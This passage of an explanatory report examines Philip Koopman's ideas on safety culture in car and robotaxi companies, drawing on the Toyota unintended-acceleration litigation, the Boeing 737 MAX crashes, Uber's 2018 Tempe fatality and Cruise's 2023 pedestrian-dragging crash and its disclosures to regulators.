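# Philip Koopman on safety culture and organizational failure in autonomous vehicle companies

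## What does Koopman mean by safety culture?

Public debate about the safety of automated vehicles mostly concerns the technology, such as what the sensors can detect or how the crash rate compares with a human driver's. Philip Koopman, an engineer and faculty emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this leaves out the company. He says safety also depends on whether people inside the firm look for hazards and report bad news to their superiors, and on whether its leaders act on it. He bases this argument on corporate failures at Toyota, Boeing, Uber and Cruise.

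Koopman was a US Navy submarine officer early in his career. He works on embedded systems, the computers built into cars, pipelines and medical devices. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an interview on the Embedded podcast, he said he had worked in that field since about 1980 and on self-driving safety since the mid-1990s, and had stopped counting his design reviews at 200. He originated UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products, and taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2025, according to Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025). He wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) mainly for regulators and engineers. *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) is for a somewhat wider audience and covers any machine-learning system that acts on the physical world. He also has a stake in the subject, because stricter safety rules would bring business to people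 who do his kind of work. He testified for plaintiffs suing Toyota, works as a consultant, and co-founded Edge Case Research, which sells tools and services for testing and validating autonomous vehicles, according to The Org's *Phil Koopman*. This work has also let him see inside companies that publish little about their engineering.

The phrase "safety culture" entered engineering after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in its account of what happened. Later works, including the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter on commercial aviation, build on the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, who described a culture as a set of shared assumptions that a group learns by coping with its problems and then teaches to newcomers as the correct way to think.

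### The working definition

In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman writes that in a strong safety culture, all employees have an incentive to tell their managers about a problem and "good reason to believe" that the managers will do something about it. He refers readers to section 2.11 of *Embodied AI Safety* for more. Testifying in a Toyota case in 2013, he defined safety culture more loosely as how the organization as a whole treats safety, according to the condensed quotations that Benjaminson (2014) published in *Aircraft safety engineer Geoff Barrance grasps the nettle of Dr. Koopman's testimony*.

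The definition has two conditions, and a company can fail either one. A firm that pays bonuses for meeting launch dates and nothing for finding hazards fails the first, however often its managers say they welcome reports. If a firm receives reports but doesn't act on them, it fails the second condition, and before long the first as well, because staff learn that reporting takes effort and gains them nothing. The words "good reason" make the definition demanding, because employees need evidence for their confidence, most obviously what management did with the last report.

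Koopman's definition differs from the one in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems. O'Reilly's *Safety Culture* summarizes the ISO definition as the enduring values, attitudes, motivations and knowledge of an organization that puts safety above competing goals. Koopman's definition doesn't list values or rank goals. An investigator with access to a company's records could check whether the company meets much of this definition by tracing who raised which problem and what happened next.

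Koopman also separates culture from the safety management system (SMS), the formal arrangements that a company makes for safety. An SMS has four parts, which come from aviation:

- Safety policy commits the company to stated objectives and names who answers for them.
- Risk management identifies hazards, rates them and reduces them.
- Safety assurance checks, through monitoring and audits, that those measures work.
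- Safety promotion covers training and communication.

Koopman thinks that a company without a safety management system (SMS) should stop testing on public roads until it has one. But he calls an SMS only a "down-payment" on safety culture. He illustrates this with the safety driver, the person in a test vehicle who must watch the road and take over when the automation errs. People are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and a rule telling safety drivers to stay alert will not keep them alert. Somebody has to check the monitoring data for signs that attention is slipping, and change the work when it is.

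### Why engineering does not settle the matter

Koopman makes his general argument in parts, across papers, testimony and interviews. He states each of the four steps below, but the chain linking them is this report's reconstruction.

Koopman's account of safety culture begins with the state of the technology. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a House subcommittee that the AI driving autonomous vehicles copes well with what its training covered but is "bad at surprises". He cited robotaxis that had run over charged fire hoses and dragged downed power lines along a street. Better code would not remove the problem, because software can meet every written requirement and still be dangerous if a requirement is missing. He gave Embedded the hypothetical example of a rental scooter programmed to brake when the rider's payment fails. If nobody wrote down that it must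 not brake hard at speed, nobody will test for that, and the scooter will throw the rider even though its code is flawless.

Testing cannot find every remaining hazard. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 billion simulated miles that draw on those data. A substantial share of the events that happen once in 100 million miles will still be missing from the data. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 different hazards, each occurring at random once per 100 million miles on average. Each has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 100 million miles, so about 18 of the 50 would go unrecorded. Together, those 18 would occur about once every 5.5 million miles after launch. Not all of them would kill anyone, but a few that did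 could push a developer past a promised rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

The argument from mileage is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, when Koopman put robotaxi experience at one to three million miles per company, against roughly 100 million miles per fatal crash for human drivers. The largest fleets have driven far more since. But software changes, and Koopman and Wagner doubted that any developer could afford to gather full-scale road evidence again before each update. In June 2026 Koopman told a conference that "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices" (James 2026).

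Where testing leaves gaps, people have to use judgment. According to Koopman and Wagner, only large-scale deployment can settle how safe the vehicle is, but nobody can confidently justify deploying at that scale until they know how safe it is. Someone must still decide whether to go ahead. Koopman told Congress that the people who decide work under "tremendous financial and competitive pressure", with a strong incentive to cut corners and "bet on getting lucky" until the next milestone or funding round.

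Koopman argues that self-interest may not be enough to make a robotaxi company's executives careful, even though a bad crash can destroy the company, because the penalty for cutting corners may come only after the next round of funding has closed. This argument from incentives is plausible and gives a reason to expect executives to give way under pressure, but only the records of particular companies can show whether they did.

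In the last step of their argument, Koopman and Wagner would let a developer deploy with some uncertainty left, provided that it has validated the design as far as practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, committed itself to learning from operations, and built a strong safety culture. Near misses are usually far more common than crashes, so if a company tracks them down and fixes their causes, its confidence can grow faster than the number of people hurt. This works only if someone reports the near misses and managers spend money on them. Koopman adds outside checks through regulators, independent assessment and the courts.

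Koopman and Wagner call a strong safety culture "absolutely essential", one of four necessary conditions, but that does not mean culture decides the outcome. Koopman came closest to that stronger claim after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, when he wrote that the point was the broken safety culture, not the technical faults or the inattentive driver. But he was writing about road tests with a safety driver on board, and he warned at the same time that the safety of testing and the safety of the finished technology are almost entirely different things. Applying the stronger claim to driverless robotaxis therefore requires further argument.

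### "Safety first" and "Safety Culture First"

Koopman does not want companies to put safety first. *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* appears to date from about spring 2026, because its companion piece, Junko Yoshida's *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, lists robotaxi mishaps from "just this April". Yoshida is a technology journalist who runs a newsletter on autonomous vehicles with Koopman. He had already made the same complaint in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which groups the safety pages of Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Motional under the heading "Safety Is Our #1 Priority".

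Koopman first objects that the slogan is untrue. He writes that no chief executive will knowingly bankrupt the company to make its cars a little safer, and that few customers would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride that is marginally safer than a $20 trip with a human driver. Investors who put more than $100 billion into the industry want a return. He adds that many people in the industry sincerely believe in safety and work hard for it.

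Koopman's second objection is that the slogan backfires. When a company promises that nothing matters more than safety, every viral video of a robotaxi making a foolish mistake looks like a broken promise. The slogan's history gives him some support. In *Safety First with Peter Norton*, Koopman and Yoshida interviewed Norton, a historian of technology, who traces "Safety First" to an American railway in 1910. By Norton's account, as Yoshida retells it, railways and factories used the phrase to shift blame for injuries onto careless workers. Carmakers adopted the phrase but dropped it in the 1920s, once critics began to ask whether motorists were the real danger.

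Koopman sorts a company's goals instead of using the slogan. For most of the goals, he also names what tends to get in the way.

| Goal | Where he thinks it belongs | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Honest public communication about safety | First | An aggressive public-relations posture |
| Regulators' safety requirements | "Highest priority" | Penalties that come late, and regulators too close to the industry |
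| Stakeholders' safety requirements | A floor, to be met "no matter what" | Pressure to survive the near term |
| The company's survival | Above its internal safety goals | Nothing: he calls this inevitable |
| Safety beyond what stakeholders require | "Nice to have" | Fair trade-offs against profit and other goals |

Two entries share the top of the list, so it is not a strict ranking, and it mixes what companies ought to do with what Koopman expects them to do. Ranking survival above safety goals creates a conflict when a company cannot afford to meet the floor. Koopman's answer is that a vehicle below the floor should not be on public roads. So survival may properly outrank only the safety above the floor, and a company that cannot reach the floor has to keep its cars off public roads, even if that puts it out of business.

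If Koopman means safety as a threshold, his view is closer to ISO 26262 than it first appears. That standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also a threshold. Putting a threshold ahead of cost and schedule is a much more modest demand than putting unlimited safety ahead of them.

"Safety Culture First" calls for a minimum standard that the company always meets and "uncompromising honesty" about whether it is meeting it. Koopman's stakeholders are passengers, other road users, cities and anyone else the vehicles affect. He wants companies to work out what each group needs, choose how to measure it, and publish the results continually. Crash statistics alone are not enough, because a robotaxi that blocks a fire station's driveway may never show up in the fatality figures, and a fleet could lower total deaths while raising the danger to pedestrians. He does not say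 who sets the minimum standard when the groups disagree, and calls the dividing line "an ongoing societal discussion".

Koopman's definition concerns employees and their managers, so it does not quite cover this honesty toward the public. A company could be frank internally and evasive with everyone else. Koopman does not spell out how the two are connected, but executives cannot truthfully tell the public whether the safety floor is being met if bad news never reaches them. He also thinks evasion itself harms a company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) blames a "reluctance to admit to a mishap" for much of the damage to Cruise after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

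A reader's comment beneath the essay raises the best objection to Koopman's claim about the slogan "safety first", which is that aviation uses it too. The comment goes no further, but people still board airliners, so the words alone cannot destroy trust. Koopman could draw a reply from the Center for Auto Safety's *Automated Vehicle expert Phillip Koopman*, where he said that aircraft are safe because their makers do rigorous engineering and bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration check it, whereas nobody requires American carmakers to follow their own industry's safety standards. If that is right, the slogan does little harm where outsiders can verify it, and the robotaxi industry's problem is the missing verification more than the wording. That would be a narrower thesis than the essay's. Koopman presents his claim that the slogan loses companies trust as a position, and he offers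 no survey or other measurement to support it.

The same reader's second point bears on the definition of safety culture. Aviation relies on people such as pilots to notice and report near misses, but a robotaxi has no driver to file a report. The company learns of near misses through software logs and remote assistance, the staff at a distance who help a vehicle when it gets stuck, and both can miss incidents. Koopman and Wagner partly address this with safety performance indicators. These are operating measures, including near misses, that a company tracks against its argument for why the vehicle is safe. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) presents the same indicators as a way to build a "just culture", in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. But an employee still has to decide which events the software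 should flag, and that employee needs the same incentive to look for trouble as everyone else.

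## What does Koopman conclude from Toyota and the Boeing 737 MAX?

Koopman's most detailed evidence about a company's safety culture comes from a lawsuit against Toyota over a fatal crash. In October 2013 he testified for the plaintiffs in Oklahoma and told the jury that Toyota's safety culture was defective. Much of what he has since written about carmakers draws on that litigation. He has said far less about Boeing.

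### The Bookout crash

Unintended acceleration is when a car speeds up without the driver telling it to. The problem drew national attention in August 2009, when a Lexus reached more than 100 mph in San Diego and crashed, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and his three passengers. The accepted explanation was that the wrong floor mats had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars over floor mats, and later over sticking pedals.

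Neither recall covered the 2005 Camry that Jean Bookout was driving in September 2007, when it sped down an Oklahoma exit ramp. She pulled the parking brake and left a 150-foot skid mark before the car hit an embankment, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm highly critical of Toyota. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died.

Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake, while the plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle. The throttle is the valve that lets air into the engine. In older cars a cable pulled it open, but in the Camry sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens. A computer fault can therefore open the throttle, at least in principle, and the brakes may not stop the car. The brakes rely on vacuum from the engine, and a driver who pumps the brake pedal at full throttle soon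 uses it up. Holding the car then takes an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal, compared with 15 to 44 pounds normally, according to regulators' figures that Koopman (2014) presented in his lecture *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*.

The plaintiffs had two software experts. Michael Barr, who had led a team that read Toyota's source code, testified about what caused the crash. Koopman testified about the design and the engineering process without having read the code. He had asked to read it, but Toyota objected and a federal judge handling related lawsuits refused, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). For his opinions on code quality, he relied on summaries by NASA and by Barr's team.

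Koopman's main technical point was that the throttle had a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone can make the whole system unsafe. The Camry had two pedal sensors and two processors, but both sensor signals went through the same converter on the same chip. If the converter failed, it could produce two wrong readings that agreed with each other, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. Koopman told the jury that a safe design gives each processor its own inputs and shuts the system down when the processors disagree.

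Toyota had driven its cars about 35 million miles in tests, which Koopman put at roughly a million hours. He compared that with the 145 million hours that one year's production of Camrys would spend on the road each year. A fault too rare to show up in the tests could still occur many times a year across the fleet. He later made a similar argument about robotaxi mileage.

The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could consider punitive damages.

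### What the Toyota documents show about the company

Koopman took his evidence about the organization largely from Toyota's own witnesses and documents. Toyota reviewed only some of its software, and did so informally. It had no bug tracking system and no configuration management, the record-keeping that lets engineers recover exactly which software and tools they used. In a 2007 document listing the usual steps of software development, several of the checking steps were marked "no knowledge at Toyota". A supplier, Denso, did the low-level design. Koopman testified that Toyota could not check Denso's code itself and had no certificate from an outsider who had checked it.

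The testimony of one Toyota investigator is better evidence of a bad culture than the missing procedures, since a company can lack procedures and still want to hear about problems. He examined cars after customers complained, and had looked into between 10 and 50 reports of unintended acceleration. When a lawyer asked whether software might have caused any of them, he said no, because Toyota had a failsafe. Koopman told the jury that this was a serious cultural problem, because the investigator could find nothing else wrong with the cars and had ruled out software in advance. Koopman wrote more generally in his blog post *Safety Culture* (2014) that believing a class of defect to be so impossible that nobody needs to look for it is "a sure sign of a defective safety culture".

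An internal Toyota email from September 2007 is harder to interpret. Its author wrote that "technology such as failsafe is not part of the Toyota's engineering division's DNA", and that carrying on as before "would not be a good thing". Barr read it out in court, and Koopman later used it in his lecture. The email suggests a weakness in Toyota's engineering, but it also shows an employee being candid about that weakness, which is what a good safety culture should produce. By Koopman's own definition of safety culture, what managers did next matters most, and he doesn't trace that in the lecture. The plaintiffs' lawyers also picked these documents because they looked bad, though Toyota could answer them at trial.

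Koopman judged Toyota against guidelines that the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) published in 1994. They recommend that an independent assessor confirm that engineers are following the required practices, and that people who did not do the work review it. They also call for a "fear free but responsible culture" in which staff report errors. American law did not require any of this. Koopman told the jury that Toyota was free to choose another standard that was about as good, but that he had seen only narrow coding rules. The record he describes falls well short of the guidelines on assessment and review. He has much less evidence that staff were afraid to report errors, because the investigator seems to have been sincere in his belief and not afraid to speak.

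Koopman has since changed how he talks about safety as a priority. In 2013 he told the jury that safety is either "at the top of the list always, or it's not", and in the 2014 post he wanted everyone involved to "put safety first". He now criticizes companies for promising to put safety first. His later standard is a minimum that the company always meets, which fits the Toyota evidence better because he faulted Toyota for falling below accepted practice.

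In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a separate criminal case. Federal prosecutors had accused the company of concealing problems with floor mats and sticking pedals and misleading consumers about them. They deferred prosecution for three years while an independent reviewer examined Toyota's safety processes. Neither problem involved software, so the settlement is not evidence that the software was defective, as Koopman makes clear in his lecture. It does bear on how honest Toyota was with the public, which he counts as part of putting safety culture first.

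### From Toyota to the rest of the industry

Koopman widened the argument in *Automotive Safety Practices vs. Accepted Principles* (2018), a paper for the SAFECOMP conference on computer safety. It draws on lawsuits against several manufacturers over cars from roughly 2002 to 2010. He writes that at least some of these manufacturers relied on testing, discounted faults they could not reproduce or thought "unrealistic", and blamed drivers instead.

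These habits reinforce one another. Designers plan for a broken wire or a crashed computer but dismiss stranger faults as unrealistic, a word that comes up again in the Cruise case. When a customer reports unintended acceleration, the car usually behaves normally in the workshop and has no stored error code. An engineer can force a fault by altering the software to corrupt its memory, but defense lawyers object that the customer never drove the altered version. That leaves driver error as the explanation. Official records therefore attribute few deaths to software, so regulators struggle to show that a software safety rule would be worth its cost.

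The legal system also gives a carmaker that expects lawsuits a reason not to commission an independent assessment. A favorable assessment would help its defense, but an unfavorable one can count against it in court. Messy code can also be an advantage, because the other side's experts need more time and money to find a defect in it. A company that responded to these incentives would keep its own bad news from being recorded. Koopman doesn't establish how often companies reasoned this way.

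Koopman is less convincing on driver error. He cites an older analysis of 997 "reasons/excuses" for crashes, in which 29 cases involved vehicle failure and only one driver had hit the accelerator instead of the brake. He takes this as evidence that cars malfunction more often than people press the wrong pedal. But drivers who press the wrong pedal often think it was the brake, so a list of excuses will undercount them. His discussion of the Audi 5000, a car at the center of a similar scare in the 1980s, is better. Some of those cars did surge without a command, which startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal, so a single crash could involve both a defect and a driver's mistake.

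The paper is based on Koopman's personal experience of litigation over older cars, as he acknowledges. He also says that carmakers vary widely and discloses that he was involved in ongoing lawsuits concerning Toyota and Ford.

### Did software cause the crash?

Before the trial, a NASA team had studied Toyota's throttle system in 2010 and 2011 and found no software cause. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, then announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". Koopman says LaHood went further than NASA, which in his reading "did not exonerate" the system. The team had little time and did not analyze the software on the second processor. It also believed that the 2005 car's memory had error-correcting hardware, apparently because Toyota had told it so, but the memory had none. These are good reasons not to treat NASA's work as conclusive,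 but they aren't evidence of a defect.

Barr went further than Koopman and named a probable cause. He testified that a program he called Task X, which set the throttle angle and ran many of the failsafes, had most likely stopped working and left the throttle open. The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) includes Barr's statement that the jury found that software defects were the direct cause of the crash.

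David Cummings, a software engineer, disputed Barr's theory of the cause, but not Koopman's testimony about process, in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* in December 2016. One important issue is a failsafe on the second processor, which should have closed the throttle after about a fifth of a second if Task X had died and the driver then pressed or released the brake. Koopman points out in his lecture that a driver whose foot was already on the brake would have had to lift it off completely to trigger the failsafe. So Barr's theory seems to require that Bookout was already braking when the task died and never fully let go. That is possible, but there is no record of whether it happened.

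A year later, Cummings (2017) turned to Koopman in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, complaining that the "first expert" had condemned code he had never seen. Koopman had told the jury that Toyota's software contained some 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change, and that the right academic number was zero. Cummings downloaded the code of Ballista, a research project that Koopman had led, and counted at least 68 in 8,552 lines. At that rate, a million lines would have nearly 8,000. This is a fair criticism of Koopman's standard, which he had stated too absolutely. It does little to defend Toyota, because Ballista is a tool for testing software and doesn't control a car's engine.

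Koopman published a rebuttal within weeks, and Chapman (2017), in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, forwarded it to a mailing list for system safety specialists. Most who replied sided with Koopman. Ladkin (2017), a safety researcher, called Cummings's arguments "poor". Squair (2017) accused Cummings of demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt in a civil case, where the plaintiffs need only show that their account is more likely than not. Koopman also stresses the civil standard in his lecture, and adds that the skid marks suggest Bookout was braking against an open throttle. Squair also praised Koopman for working through Toyota's code himself, but Koopman had not done so.

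Others on the list doubted code statistics as evidence. Jones (2017) thought that the rebuttal had "shot plenty of holes" in Cummings's case, but did not know how the risk of error grows with the number of global variables. Gleirscher (2018) had run automatic code checkers on several systems that were not safety-critical, and found that far fewer than 1 percent of the warnings mattered much. His finding weakens one of Koopman's more striking figures, an estimate of some 2,700 major bugs. Koopman had divided the 81,514 violations of MISRA's coding rules that Barr reported by 30, because a Toyota study had found about one major bug for every 30 violations. According to Koopman's own lecture, the study's data came from infotainment software.

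In October 2013, a federal court effectively considered whether evidence of poor process still counts if the theory of causation fails. The case concerned a Camry that had careered through a Georgia school yard. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Judge Selna (2013) barred Barr and other experts from telling a jury that software had caused the crash, because the link was "too tenuous to be admissible". Selna had refused Koopman access to the code, but he admitted Koopman's opinion about the single point of failure. He also let other experts criticize Toyota's development process, because the test under Georgia law is whether a manufacturer chose its design reasonably.

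So the process evidence can be enough on its own in court, but it supports only part of Koopman's broader argument. The documents back his claim that Toyota had no good grounds for ruling out software, because an investigator who never considers software will never find a software fault, whatever caused the Bookout crash. To show that a weak safety culture kills people, he must also show causation, and his evidence for that from the Toyota case is a disputed jury verdict. His 2018 paper makes causation harder to show, because if several carmakers worked in much the same way, their shared habits cannot explain why Toyota in particular faced hundreds of lawsuits.

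### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees.

Koopman has commented only briefly on the 737 MAX. In *Boeing's B737 Max and Automotive 'Autopilot'*, Yoshida (2019) asked what the crashes meant for self-driving cars and quoted him as saying that an aviation autopilot is "probably easier than an automotive autopilot". That remark is about engineering difficulty, not Boeing's safety culture. A blogger, rather than Koopman, connected his Toyota lecture to the 737 MAX, in *Not To Pick On Toyota* (2019). The connection is reasonable, since a system that can endanger an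 aircraft when one sensor gives a wrong reading fails the test that Koopman described to the Oklahoma jury.

The crashes also complicate his claim that the Federal Aviation Administration's checks help keep aircraft safe, because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. That would support his case for independent assessment, but others have examined how Boeing's management handled safety in far more detail than he has.

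## What does Koopman think went wrong inside Uber and Cruise?

In the Toyota case, Koopman had to infer the effects of a weak safety culture from company documents and a disputed verdict. For Uber, he can cite federal crash investigators, who explicitly blamed the company's safety culture. For Cruise, he relies mainly on a report the company paid for.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 20 months. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019),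 the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.

The software detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, which left hard braking to the safety driver. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

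The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers, and too little effort to stop them from growing complacent about the automation. It called all three a consequence of Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also faulted the pedestrian for crossing where she did and Arizona for its light oversight of testing.

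Uber had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one, so nobody else in the car could notice a driver looking at a phone. A camera recorded the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the video. Uber also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests, without fully replacing them.

In an essay on his blog, Safe Autonomy, Koopman responded to the findings by labeling each of the popular explanations for the crash "not the point". He accepts that several of them contributed, but argues that fixing any one of them would not prevent the next death in testing. If Uber fires this driver and changes nothing else, another driver will slip into the same habits. Test software is bound to have defects, since companies test it to find them. Pedestrians will go on jaywalking where the nearest intersection is 125 yards away. That leaves the company responsible for keeping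 an alert person at the wheel, and Koopman thinks a company needs a sound safety culture to do that consistently.

It isn't clear that safety culture passes this test either. A company with excellent habits can still hire someone who watches television at the wheel, and Koopman claims only that culture is necessary. He also concedes that Volvo's automatic braking would have had a good chance of helping in Tempe. A better argument for his view is that the same weakness lay behind several failures. Uber chose to remove the second person, leave the video unwatched and do without Volvo's automatic braking, and a company that looked for hazards could have caught any of these mistakes. Koopman congratulates the NTSB on "absolutely nailing this", but he reverses its emphasis, because the NTSB put the driver ahead of the culture as a cause.

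Koopman uses statistics to answer commentators who argued that a few deaths in testing were acceptable for the sake of progress, since human drivers killed about 100 people in the United States on the same day. American drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, kill roughly one pedestrian per 500 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of pedestrian deaths for a hypothetical test fleet that has driven 5 million miles is 5/500, or 0.01, and the chance of even one is about 1 percent. A death that early therefore suggests either very bad luck or testing that is far more dangerous than ordinary driving.

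A single death is not enough to estimate how much more dangerous the test fleet was than the national average. That average includes highway miles with few pedestrians, so the expected rate for a fleet that tests in cities is somewhat higher. But even if city streets were five times as dangerous, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.05. Koopman's conclusion that the "budget" for deaths at that stage of testing was zero holds up well.

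### The Cruise crash

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, had taken the safety drivers out of many of its cars by 2023. At 9:29 PM on October 2 that year, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a traffic light side by side in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and its driver fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

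The robotaxi moved because its software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed it to respond to a side impact by pulling out of traffic and reaching a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state, which is not necessarily the safest option. It waited about a twentieth of a second before moving. It might have gone on for 100 feet, but it stopped because a wheel was spinning against the woman's legs and the software treated this as a fault.

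Cruise's public account centered on the Nissan. Even in January 2024, a blog post by Cruise stated that its vehicle "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, rejects that. He argues there and in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the story of the bad human driver, though true, hid several faults in the robotaxi:

- It sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was in the crosswalk in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be gone in time.
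- It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan on paths that led to a collision, but the software did not consider that they might collide. It then lost track of her.
- She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at once would have avoided her, but the software took about half a second to command it, and by then the car had covered roughly 14 of the 21.5 feet between them.
- Her legs were visible to a side camera while the car dragged her, but the software did not recognize them.

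The first of these faults matters most to Koopman's case, because a slower car would have had more time for everything that followed. In *Lessons*, though, he slightly overstates the law when he writes that California requires a driver to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The statute, which he quotes in the other paper, also allows "any other action" necessary to keep the pedestrian safe. Speeding up toward her still looks hard to defend. Koopman grants that some braking delay may be unavoidable, so the word "unavoidably" could be fair for a real computer driver that was already going that fast, though it is wrong for an ideal one.

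### How the bad news moved through Cruise

Most of what outsiders know about the company's response comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators. The lawyers went through more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The times below come from the report and from detailed notes on it by Luu, a programmer.

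| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Oct. 2, 9:29 PM | The robotaxi sends a video clip to remote assistance contractors in Arizona, who connect within seconds |
| 9:49 PM | Cruise's incident team logs a minor collision |
| 10:17 PM | More contractors reach the scene, and one photographs blood and skin on the road |
| 11:31 PM | Cruise raises the crash to its most serious category |
| Oct. 3, 3:45 AM | An engineer posts in an internal channel with 77 members that the car drove on after stopping, apparently with the pedestrian underneath |
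| 6:00 to 6:45 AM | A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discusses the dragging, and so do senior leaders |
| 10:30 AM | Cruise briefs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 AM | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it |
| 12:40 PM | Engineering and safety staff ask whether to ground the fleet, and the two top executives decide against it |
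| 2:37 PM | Cruise files a required crash report with NHTSA that leaves out the dragging |

Koopman writes that the contractors in Arizona seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. He is probably right, but the evidence is thin. In notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote operator described bumps that "you could see and hear", and another said that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers never got to question either operator and, as Fortune (2024) reported, could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. Koopman is slightly wrong that the 3:45 AM message reached at least 100 employees. The channel had 77 members then, although more than 100 employees had been told before the briefings began.

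By Koopman's definition of safety culture, Cruise's staff did better than its managers. The engineer who posted at 3:45 AM had worked out what happened from the remote assistance data. A colleague messaged him during the 6:00 AM meeting to make sure somebody raised it. Later that day, staff asked the chief executive whether the cars should stay on the road. Employees reported the problem, but management did too little about it. However, what the contractors knew took more than six hours to reach headquarters, and it got there only because an employee went looking.

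### Koopman's diagnosis

Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but dropped it that night as "too manually intensive". An unnamed former industry executive quoted by Luu gave a plausible reason why a company might be so unprepared: "You get terrible at incidents if you can cover up the small ones". Staff in the online "war room" were supposed to work out how the crash had happened, but they focused almost exclusively on press coverage. Cruise had a real grievance about early stories, which left out the Nissan. But its communications staff were still telling reporters that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact hours after senior members of the team knew this was false.

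Koopman also faults Cruise for not calling a safety stand-down, a voluntary halt while a company examines what went wrong. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case" and thought Cruise's overall record did not justify stopping. The company counted it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Koopman replies that a rare event can still be an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe. His arithmetic from Tempe also applies here, since five million miles is far too few to show that a fleet rarely kills or maims pedestrians. Cruise staff had described this kind of crash as "unrealistic", a word Koopman had objected to when carmakers used it. He thinks it is quite foreseeable that a car will knock someone into the next lane.

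His third complaint is that Cruise did not volunteer that its car had dragged the woman. Before the NHTSA briefing, a senior Cruise lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue", but the team decided to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody asked about the dragging. At a meeting that afternoon the video played properly, and San Francisco officials noticed at once that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

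Koopman thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. City emergency crews had complained dozens of times about robotaxis getting in their way. In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV then made the company cut back its fleet. He reads these incidents as warnings, and suspects that business and publicity drove the decision more than safety did, though this is a guess about motive that the Quinn Emanuel report doesn't examine. Tempe shows that a safety driver can fail, but the Cruise case would have demanded much less of one. Anybody in the driver's seat who felt the car run over a person would very probably have kept it from moving again.

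### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

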